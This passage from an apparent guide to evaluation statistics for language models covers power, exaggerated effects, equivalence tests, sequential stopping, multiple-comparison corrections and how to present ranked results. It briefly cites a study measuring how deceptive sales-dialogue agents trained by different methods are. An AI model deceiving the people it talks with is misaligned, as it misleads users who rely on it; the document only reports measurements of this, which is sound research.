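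Statisticians call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) credits the terms to Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), and the standard reference is Gelman and Carlin (2014). According to *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), Gelman and Carlin simulated a study with 6% power and found that significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time. The calculation behind the table gives nearly the same figures when the true effect is a quarter of its standard error.

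Significant results from low-powered comparisons also overstate effects in psychology. In *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019), a comparison of two groups of 48 people has 40% power, and its significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.58 on average.

The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. The average over all the teams, including those that found nothing significant, would be close to the true lead, so publishing every result would remove most of the bias from the literature. Researchers can also shrink noisy estimates towards zero, using the typical effects in earlier experiments as a guide. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) covers this approach and cautions that a badly chosen guide can leave the bias in place or increase it.

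The simplest way to check a single surprising result is to repeat the study. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) explains that nobody has selected the second result for being significant, so it has no special tendency to be too large. The repeat should be larger than the original study. If the true lead is 0.03 and the first study found 0.042, a team that plans its follow-up around 0.042 will again choose about 100 scenarios and have only a 51% chance of success. A failure might then look like evidence that the first result was false.

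### Published improvements and what tests can detect

In 2020, Card and colleagues found that language researchers routinely looked for differences too small for their tests to detect reliably. On MRPC, a test of 1,725 sentence pairs, they estimated a minimum detectable difference of 1.62 percentage points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.63. The most common human evaluation design had three people rate each of 100 items. With the variation typical of most of their datasets, this design had adequate power only if the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests in that survey have long been too easy for newer models, but the problem has persisted with language-model judges.

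In September 2026, Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* measured how large a gap between systems must be to count as significant, using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. Nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5 on questions from three public benchmarks and one new set. With a single judge and each test's usual number of questions, the smallest significant gap ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median of 60 published improvements that Anand collected on comparable scales was 0.28. For MT-Bench, the only test with enough published results for a direct comparison, all 17 improvements were smaller than the 0.54 points needed for significance.

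Anand calls these thresholds minimum detectable differences, but multiplies the standard error by 1.96 instead of 2.80, so they correspond to about 50% power. For 80% power, the MT-Bench threshold would rise to about 0.77.

Other features of the study make the thresholds too high. The nine judges include a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, which adds disagreement. Anand also used a general scoring guide, and MT-Bench's own instructions gave somewhat lower thresholds. The thresholds also allow for differences between judges, so a claim about one named judge has a lower threshold. Even with these adjustments, the median MT-Bench improvement of 0.17 is probably too small to show that judges in general would prefer the new system. The improvement could still be real, since a test with low power can't rule it out.

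Judges agreed much more when Anand asked which of two answers was better. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, and the median published improvement in win rates was only 7.0 points. A team using this format should therefore show every pair in both orders. Even with both orders, 37 of 53 published improvements were below the threshold for significance.

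In Anand's results on MT-Bench, the best use of 120 judge calls was 30 questions with four judges each, and the best use of 1,080 calls was 108 questions with ten judges each. Having the same judge score the same answer twice was never worthwhile.

### Detectable and worthwhile differences

With enough dialogues, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If the team used 10,000 scenarios with 4 dialogues each, the standard error would be 0.0015, and a lead of 0.004 would be highly significant, even though few people would retrain a model for a gain that small.

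The team should therefore decide on the smallest difference that matters before it sees any results. This is a practical judgment, not a statistical one. A difference of 0.01 may not justify choosing method B if it costs ten times as much to train as A, but the same difference may matter a great deal if the score measures how often a model gives dangerous medical advice. Scores from a judge are hard to interpret directly, so it can help to find out how large a difference has to be before people notice it in the dialogues.

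Suppose the team decides that differences smaller than 0.02 don't matter, then finds that B leads by 0.01 with a standard error of 0.015. The lead isn't significant, but this doesn't show that the methods are equal. The 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, so B could be better by twice the smallest difference that matters.

*Equivalence testing* is the proper way to support a claim that two methods perform about the same. It reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the difference is too large to ignore unless there is enough evidence against that. The team tests two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that B is better by 0.02 or more, and that B is worse by 0.02 or more. If the team rejects both, it can call the methods equivalent within 0.02. The true difference can't be beyond both limits at once, so the risk of a false claim of equivalence is at most 5%.

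Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors each way, lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. The following invented results show how this differs from a test of significance:

| Observed lead of B | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.015 | −0.019 to 0.039 | −0.015 to 0.035 | Undecided |
| 0.002 | 0.005 | −0.008 to 0.012 | −0.006 to 0.010 | Equivalent |
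| 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.006 to 0.018 | 0.007 to 0.017 | B is better, but not by enough to matter |
| 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 | 0.032 to 0.048 | B is better by enough to matter |

Showing equivalence takes a large study. With 100 scenarios and 4 dialogues each, the 90% interval extends 0.025 each way, so the team couldn't claim equivalence even if the observed difference were zero. It would need about 490 scenarios for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the methods were truly equal.

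The two KTO variants in the deception study look interchangeable, since they differ by only 0.01. With 400 independent dialogues each, the 90% interval for that difference would run from −0.013 to 0.033, which is too wide to show equivalence within 0.02. With 2,400 each, it would run from just above 0 to just below 0.02, which is barely narrow enough. Even then, the result would be convincing only if the researchers had chosen the 0.02 margin in advance, because a margin chosen afterward can be made to fit any result.

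### Adding dialogues until the result is significant

The running example's p-value is about 0.05. A team with that result will be tempted to sample more dialogues and test again, stopping if the new result is significant and continuing if it isn't. This makes a false winner more likely, even though more data should give a better answer, because each test is another opportunity for a difference to look significant by chance and the team never adds dialogues to check a result it likes.

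Suppose that A and B are equally good, and the team runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after every 100 scenarios until it reaches 500. The probability that at least one of the five tests is significant is about 14%. With 20 evenly spaced tests, it is about 25%. If the team kept testing indefinitely, it would eventually get a significant result.

A *sequential design* allows early stopping without raising the false positive rate. The team decides in advance when it will look at the results and sets a stricter threshold for each look. For example, it could plan 200 scenarios with 4 dialogues each, and look at the results after the first 100 scenarios and again at the end. In the common O'Brien–Fleming design, the z-score has to exceed 2.80 at the first look or 1.98 at the second. The overall false positive rate is then 5%, and the power to detect a lead of 0.03 is still about 80%.

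If B's true lead is 0.06, this team has an 88% chance of stopping after 100 of its 200 scenarios. If the true lead is 0.03, it will usually need all 200. With the z-score of 2.0 in the running example, the team would have continued.

Estimates from studies that stop early are still too large on average. This team can stop at the first look only if it observes a lead of at least 0.042, which is 40% too high if the true lead is 0.03. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* cites Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers (2018), who found a similar bias among studies that stopped early, which grew as power fell. A sequential design is therefore more reliable for concluding that B is better than for estimating by how much.

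A team that mainly wants a good estimate can stop sampling dialogues when the standard error reaches a target. To detect a difference of 0.03 with 80% power, the target is 0.03/2.80, or about 0.011. This rule doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so it doesn't favour lucky results.

A team that has already looked at its results without a plan can't later call that the first look of a sequential design. The cleanest solution is to treat the first 100 scenarios as a pilot, write about 200 new ones, and test only on the new ones.

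## Ranking several methods and presenting the results

The calculations so far compare two methods, but most results tables rank several, and each pair of methods is a separate comparison. A table of m methods has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 11 methods give 55 comparisons.

Liu and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment*, give a table of exactly this size, with five scores for each of 11 models that answer spoken requests. That makes 275 pairwise comparisons. The table has no error bars, although Liu and Liu write that the differences they highlight in the discussion exceed their 95% confidence intervals. On the first score, two neighbouring models have 71.8% and 72.4%, and another two have 69.7% and 70.1%. A reader can't tell whether either pair would stay in the same order if the models were tested again.

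If 11 methods were equally good and a team tested every pair at the 5% level, it would find 2.75 false differences on average. The probability of finding at least one is about 68%, assuming that every pair has the same standard error. (For 55 unrelated tests it would be 94%, but these pairs share methods, so their errors tend to occur together.)

### Why the top score is usually too high

A method can rank first because it is good, lucky, or both. Suppose eight methods are equally good and their mean scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.017. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the centre, so the top score will on average be about 0.024 above the true mean that all eight share. This is most of the 0.03 lead in the running example.

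The excess grows slowly with the number of methods, from 0.010 for two to 0.032 for twenty. It shrinks when all the methods are tested on the same scenarios, because an easy set raises every score without favouring any method. With the running example's paired standard error of 0.015, the leader of eight equal methods would be about 0.015 above their average. But luck in training affects each method separately. With one training run per method and the between-run standard deviation of 0.02 used earlier, the excess rises to 0.032.

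A method that is truly far ahead will lead regardless of luck, so its score has almost no bias. The bias is worst when the leading scores are close together, which is also when people care most about the order. As with training runs, a team can remove the bias by retesting the leaders, here on new scenarios, and reporting only the new scores.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01 to count as significant. The probability of one or more false positives is then at most 5%, because each test contributes at most 1%.

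*Holm's correction* gives the same guarantee but finds more real differences. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4, the third with 0.05/3 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the earlier results count as significant.

Holm's procedure has at most a 5% chance of accepting any difference that isn't real, even when the tests are related. If k of the m comparisons involve no true difference, the procedure can have accepted at most the m − k real differences before its first mistake. At least k comparisons then remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the p-values from the k comparisons with no true difference to be below 0.05/k, which has a probability of at most k × 0.05/k = 5%.

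*False-discovery control* allows some false positives but keeps their expected share of the reported differences below a chosen level. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × 1/m, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/m and so on. It accepts the result with the largest p-value that meets its threshold, along with all results that have smaller p-values.

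Here are five invented p-values from comparisons with a baseline:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Without a correction, four of the five would count as significant. Holm's correction suits a paper's main claims, since a single false winner could mislead readers. False-discovery control suits a first screening of many methods, when the team will retest the ones that pass. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and comparisons between all pairs of methods may not meet that condition exactly.

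The number of tests should include every comparison the team made, even unreported ones. Chandrahas applied this rule to a table of nine models from the Llama 3 report, with accuracies on MMLU, a test of 14,042 general-knowledge questions. Nine models make 36 pairs. After Holm's correction for 36 tests, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including a 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of these three gaps is more than two standard errors wide by the formula for success rates, so all three would have been significant without the correction.

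A team can also run fewer tests. If it decides in advance to compare ten new methods only with a baseline, it needs 10 tests instead of 55, and each has a less strict threshold, but the team then can't claim a ranking of the ten new methods.

### Intervals for ranks

Suppose the team in the running example also tests methods C and D on the same 100 scenarios. The invented means are 0.65 for B, 0.64 for C, 0.62 for A and 0.55 for D, and the difference between any two means has a paired standard error of 0.015. The team can use the scenario bootstrap described earlier to check how stable this order is. It ranks the four means in each resampled list of scenarios, then reports for each method the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

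B would come first in about 74% of the draws, C in 25% and A in 1%. The rank intervals are 1 to 2 for B, 1 to 3 for C and 2 to 3 for A, while D is always fourth.

These intervals are somewhat too narrow when methods are nearly tied, because the bootstrap starts from the observed means, which already include the luck that put B first. If eight methods were equally good, the observed leader would typically still rank first in nearly half of the draws.

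A more cautious way to rank the methods is to use the corrected pairwise tests. A method's best possible rank is one plus the number of methods that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of methods minus the number that are significantly worse. After Holm's correction for six pairs, D is significantly worse than the other three, but the difference between B and A is no longer significant. A, B and C could each have any rank from 1 to 3.

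### Twenty versions of DPO

Besides the main comparison of training algorithms, Li trained plain DPO and 19 modified versions of it with five seeds each, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on the maths problems in GSM8K. The versions differ from plain DPO mainly in their loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimize. Li compared each of the 19 with plain DPO, using a significance threshold of 0.05/19 = 0.0026.

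| Method | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| Plain DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

None of the 19 methods was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Holm's correction and false-discovery control at 5% give the same result. False-discovery control at 10% would also count ORPO and DPOP as better and AlphaPO as worse.

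The data don't support Li's strong conclusion that people can safely use plain DPO and that new loss functions bring negligible gains. With five runs per method and plain DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Detecting a difference with 80% power at Li's threshold requires a true gap of at least 5.5 points, not the 1.0 point Li claims. The uncorrected 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the lead could be negligible or very useful.

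The seed bug described earlier affected 12 of the 20 methods, so the five runs of each affected method probably produced identical models. Yet Li reports a spread in accuracy for all 20. The p-values depend on this spread, but it is unclear what it measures, because identical models that always choose the top-scoring token should get almost identical scores.

In Li's reruns after the bug was fixed, IPO, one of the 19 modified versions of DPO, scored 3.2 points higher than plain DPO on average, and its worst run beat DPO's best by 2.4 points. The type of t-test Li used gives a p-value of about 0.01, and the difference would remain significant after Holm's correction because the reruns included only three modified versions. Three seeds are few, but Li's most reliable data suggest that IPO's advantage is real.

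The order also changed with model size. From best to worst, it was SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO at 1.5 billion parameters and SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT at 7 billion, so nine of the ten pairs reversed. Li counted an answer as correct only if it was in the required format. Under a more flexible rule, the order at 7 billion was DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, SFT, and six of the ten pairs reversed. SimPO fell from first to fourth under this rule, so its win came from better formatting. SFT's drop from first to last is more convincing because it appeared under both rules. However, the results for the larger models come from before the bug was fixed and effectively show one run per method.

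Li also describes rankings that reverse between tests, but the scores on one of those tests are too close together to rank the methods. SimPO came last of five methods on GSM8K but second on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. All five MATH scores were between 26.50% and 27.04%, a range smaller than each score's standard error of about 0.6 points.

Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and all of its training data are maths problems. It is stronger evidence that rankings can be fragile than that any particular method is best for dialogue.

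### A ranking of social agents

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, ranked training methods by the outcomes of dialogues in which two agents with private information have to agree on a practical plan, such as a meeting time or how to split a bill. A program checks that the plan satisfies both sides' private conditions, and a language-model judge checks that the conversation supports the plan. A dialogue succeeds only if it passes both checks.

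An 8-billion-parameter model trained with SFT succeeded on 62 of 240 tasks (25.8%). After further training with PaCPO, the paper's own reinforcement learning method, which rewards the turns that lead towards a workable plan, it succeeded on 76 (31.7%). This is the highest rate among the paper's training methods. If we treat the tasks as independent and the two models as unpaired, the difference of 5.8 points has a standard error of 4.1 points. The lead is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −2 to 14 points.

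Results for each task would allow a paired analysis. Tasks on which both models succeeded or both failed don't affect the difference, so the evidence depends on how the lead of 14 arose:

| Only SFT + PaCPO succeeded | Only SFT succeeded | z |
|---|---|---|
| 57 tasks | 43 tasks | 1.4 |
| 37 tasks | 23 tasks | 1.8 |
| 22 tasks | 8 tasks | 2.6 |

All three rows fit the published rates. The first is about what we would expect if one model's success on a task were unrelated to the other's. The last would be fairly strong evidence that PaCPO helped.

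Task-level data would also allow a correction for clustering, since the 240 tasks come from 60 scenarios. Each scenario has two versions with different correct plans, and the tested model plays each role in both. The correction normally widens the interval, but it might narrow it here, because a model that proposes the same plan in both versions must fail at least one, so results within a scenario could be negatively correlated.

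Kang and colleagues used one training seed and one evaluation seed for their main comparisons, so even a clear paired result would apply only to these two checkpoints. They draw some conclusions about PaCPO's design from still smaller gaps. For instance, removing the comparison between the two versions of a scenario during training lowered the success rate from 28.3% to 26.3%, a difference of five tasks.

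### Bold type and tied groups

Authors usually bold the best score in each column, as Kang and colleagues do. This makes a table easy to scan, but it gives a lead of half a standard error the same emphasis as a lead of ten standard errors. In Kang and colleagues' main comparison, which starts from a model without SFT, PaCPO had the highest success rate, with 68 successes, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had 63.

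Another option is to bold the leader and every method that isn't significantly worse, which in the four-method example means A, B and C. But small studies can detect fewer differences, so they put more methods in bold. A weak method could be in bold only because the study used few dialogues, so the table should also show the intervals.

Tied groups can also overlap. Without a correction, a slightly larger lead would make B significantly better than A, while C might still be indistinguishable from both. The three methods then wouldn't divide cleanly into a first and a second group. A common solution is to have methods share a letter when they don't differ significantly, so B would get the letter a, C the letters a and b, and A the letter b. A tie means that the study couldn't determine the order, not that the methods are equal.

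### When metrics disagree

SFT followed by PaCPO had the highest success rate in Kang and colleagues' study, but PaCPO without SFT produced a higher share of workable plans (52.9% against 48.8%) and was rated higher for achieving the agent's goal (7.8 against 7.3 out of 10). The better method depends on what the agent is for.

A team can combine several metrics into one score, but the ranking can then depend on the weights. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained therapy chatbots with a reward that adds nine skill ratings, each rescaled from 0–6 to 0–1, and subtracts 0.1 for each type of safety violation. One extra point for setting an agenda therefore adds about 0.17, which more than offsets the penalty for failing to respond to a patient in crisis. Human raters saw both better skills and fewer violations after training, so the weights didn't change whether the overall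 result was an improvement. They would matter if one method had better skills and another was safer.

It is often clearer to show the metrics separately and remove only the methods that another method beats on every metric. In the house-selling results of Abdulhai and colleagues, SFT-filtered was less deceptive and had a higher task reward than either KTO variant, so neither variant is the best choice however the two metrics are weighted. Plain SFT matched SFT-filtered on reward but was more deceptive. This leaves SFT-filtered, REINFORCE and PPO, which trade off lower deception against higher reward. REINFORCE remains only because its reward is 0.01 higher than PPO's, a difference that could easily be chance.

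For a formal test, the team can choose one main metric before seeing the results and set a limit on how much worse the others may get. For example, a sales assistant might have to reduce deception without its task reward falling by more than 0.05. The team would check that the confidence interval for the change in reward lies entirely above −0.05.

### A model table and caption

Here is how the team could present the four-method study. All the numbers and model names are invented.

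| Method | Mean score | Difference from A | Adjusted p | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.65 (0.62 to 0.68) | +0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | 0.15 | 1–3 |
| C | 0.64 (0.61 to 0.67) | +0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) | 0.38 | 1–3 |
| A (baseline) | 0.62 (0.59 to 0.65) | | | 1–3 |
| D | 0.55 (0.52 to 0.58) | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.04) | below 0.001 | 4 |

> *Sales dialogues scored from 0 to 1 (higher is better). Each row shows one checkpoint from one training run. All four checkpoints faced the same 100 scenarios, with 4 dialogues per scenario (400 per method). User simulator: Sim-2, temperature 1. Judge: Judge-3, temperature 0; neither took part in training. Parentheses contain 95% confidence intervals from the t distribution, based on scenario averages. Differences are paired by scenario. The p-values and ranks use Holm's correction for all six pairs; the intervals are uncorrected. The intervals cover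 variation between dialogues and scenarios, but not between training runs, simulators or judges. The team reran 7 dialogues after server failures, gave 9 that reached the length limit a score of 0, and excluded none.*

The column of differences is necessary because readers can't work out the standard error of a paired difference from two separate intervals. Wang points out that one error bar per model generally can't serve for every comparison in a list. The difference between two methods that behave almost identically might have a standard error of 0.005, compared with 0.02 for the difference between either one and a very different method. A team comparing only a few methods can publish the differences for all pairs in an appendix.

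When each method has several training runs, the table should also show each run's mean, because an average can hide a failed run. *Error bars*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, recommends giving the standard deviation across trained models to show how much a future model is likely to differ from the average. Readers who plan to train only one model need this figure. The standard error is for comparing the averages of two methods.

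The model caption contains everything the NeurIPS conference requires for error bars, and more. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, quotes the 2024 author checklist, under which authors should state which sources of variation the error bars include, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist's guidance on error bars doesn't require the number of scenarios, paired differences or a correction for multiple comparisons, all of which can change a ranking.

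Authors may also leave out error bars if they justify it. The guidelines from NeurIPS (2022) give the example that calculating them "would be too computationally expensive". This is a reasonable excuse for not retraining a large model, but not for leaving out the standard error over dialogues, which takes less than a second to calculate from scores the team already has.

### Tools and data

Most of these calculations need only a few lines of code. The Python libraries SciPy and statsmodels include bootstrap intervals and the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. Chandrahas's library, evalci, combines them for language-model tests and compares every pair of models in one step. It takes a table with one row per score and columns for the test item, the model and, if needed, the repeat number. For dialogues, the test item is the scenario. The team should average the repeats in each scenario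 before running the paired tests.

Publishing the score of every dialogue helps more than any choice of software. A useful file has one row per dialogue, with the method, training run, scenario, persona, repeat number, judge, score and any reason for exclusion. Other researchers can then calculate paired differences, group the dialogues by persona or compare the methods with a later one on the same scenarios. Wang's large comparison of models was possible only because other researchers had released question-level results, and Wang asks leaderboard operators to do so routinely. Chandrahas had only the nine models' average accuracies on MMLU, so had to use unpaired tests, which probably missed some real differences.

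Publishing the scenarios could spoil the test, because future models might train on them, and transcripts of real users can contain private information. A list of scores with anonymous scenario numbers avoids both problems and is enough to compute all the statistics in this section. Readers need the transcripts only if they want to score the dialogues again with another judge.

### Reading a table with missing information

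A reader can sometimes work out what a paper leaves out. Success rates are the easiest case because their standard deviation depends only on the rate. For a rate of 62% it is 49 points, so "62 ± 49" must show a standard deviation. A result of "62 ± 2.4" must show something else. If the 2.4 is a standard error from independent dialogues, then n = 0.62 × 0.38 / 0.024², or about 410. If it is half of a 95% interval, n is about 1,570. Knowing roughly how many dialogues the authors ran is then enough to tell which it is. (If neither number is plausible, the "±" may show variation between reruns or allow for clustering.)

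Readers can also work out n from rounded percentages, because each percentage must come from a whole number of successes divided by n. In Kang and colleagues' results, the untrained model succeeded on 20.42% of tasks, and the model trained with SFT and then PaCPO succeeded on 31.67%. The smallest number of tasks that can produce both rates is 240, which is the number they used.

When a paper reports standard deviations for graded scores but not n, a reader can still calculate how many independent dialogues per method a published gap needs to be significant, using the earlier formula for planning a study with 1.96 in place of 2.80. In the house-selling table, PPO's lead over REINFORCE needs about 35 dialogues per method, and the gap between the two KTO variants needs about 3,100. A reader who thinks the study used a few hundred can accept the first difference and treat the second as undecided.

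If a paper doesn't explain the "±" on a graded score, its size can suggest what it measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of individual dialogues usually have a standard deviation of 0.1 or more, as in most of the house-selling results. If a "±" of 0.01 were a standard deviation, the scores would be nearly identical, so it is more likely to be a standard error or the spread between reruns. This is only a guess, and asking the authors is more reliable.

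The correlation between two methods' scores, the intraclass correlation and the number of discarded dialogues can't be calculated from averages. Readers need the original data or a statement from the authors.
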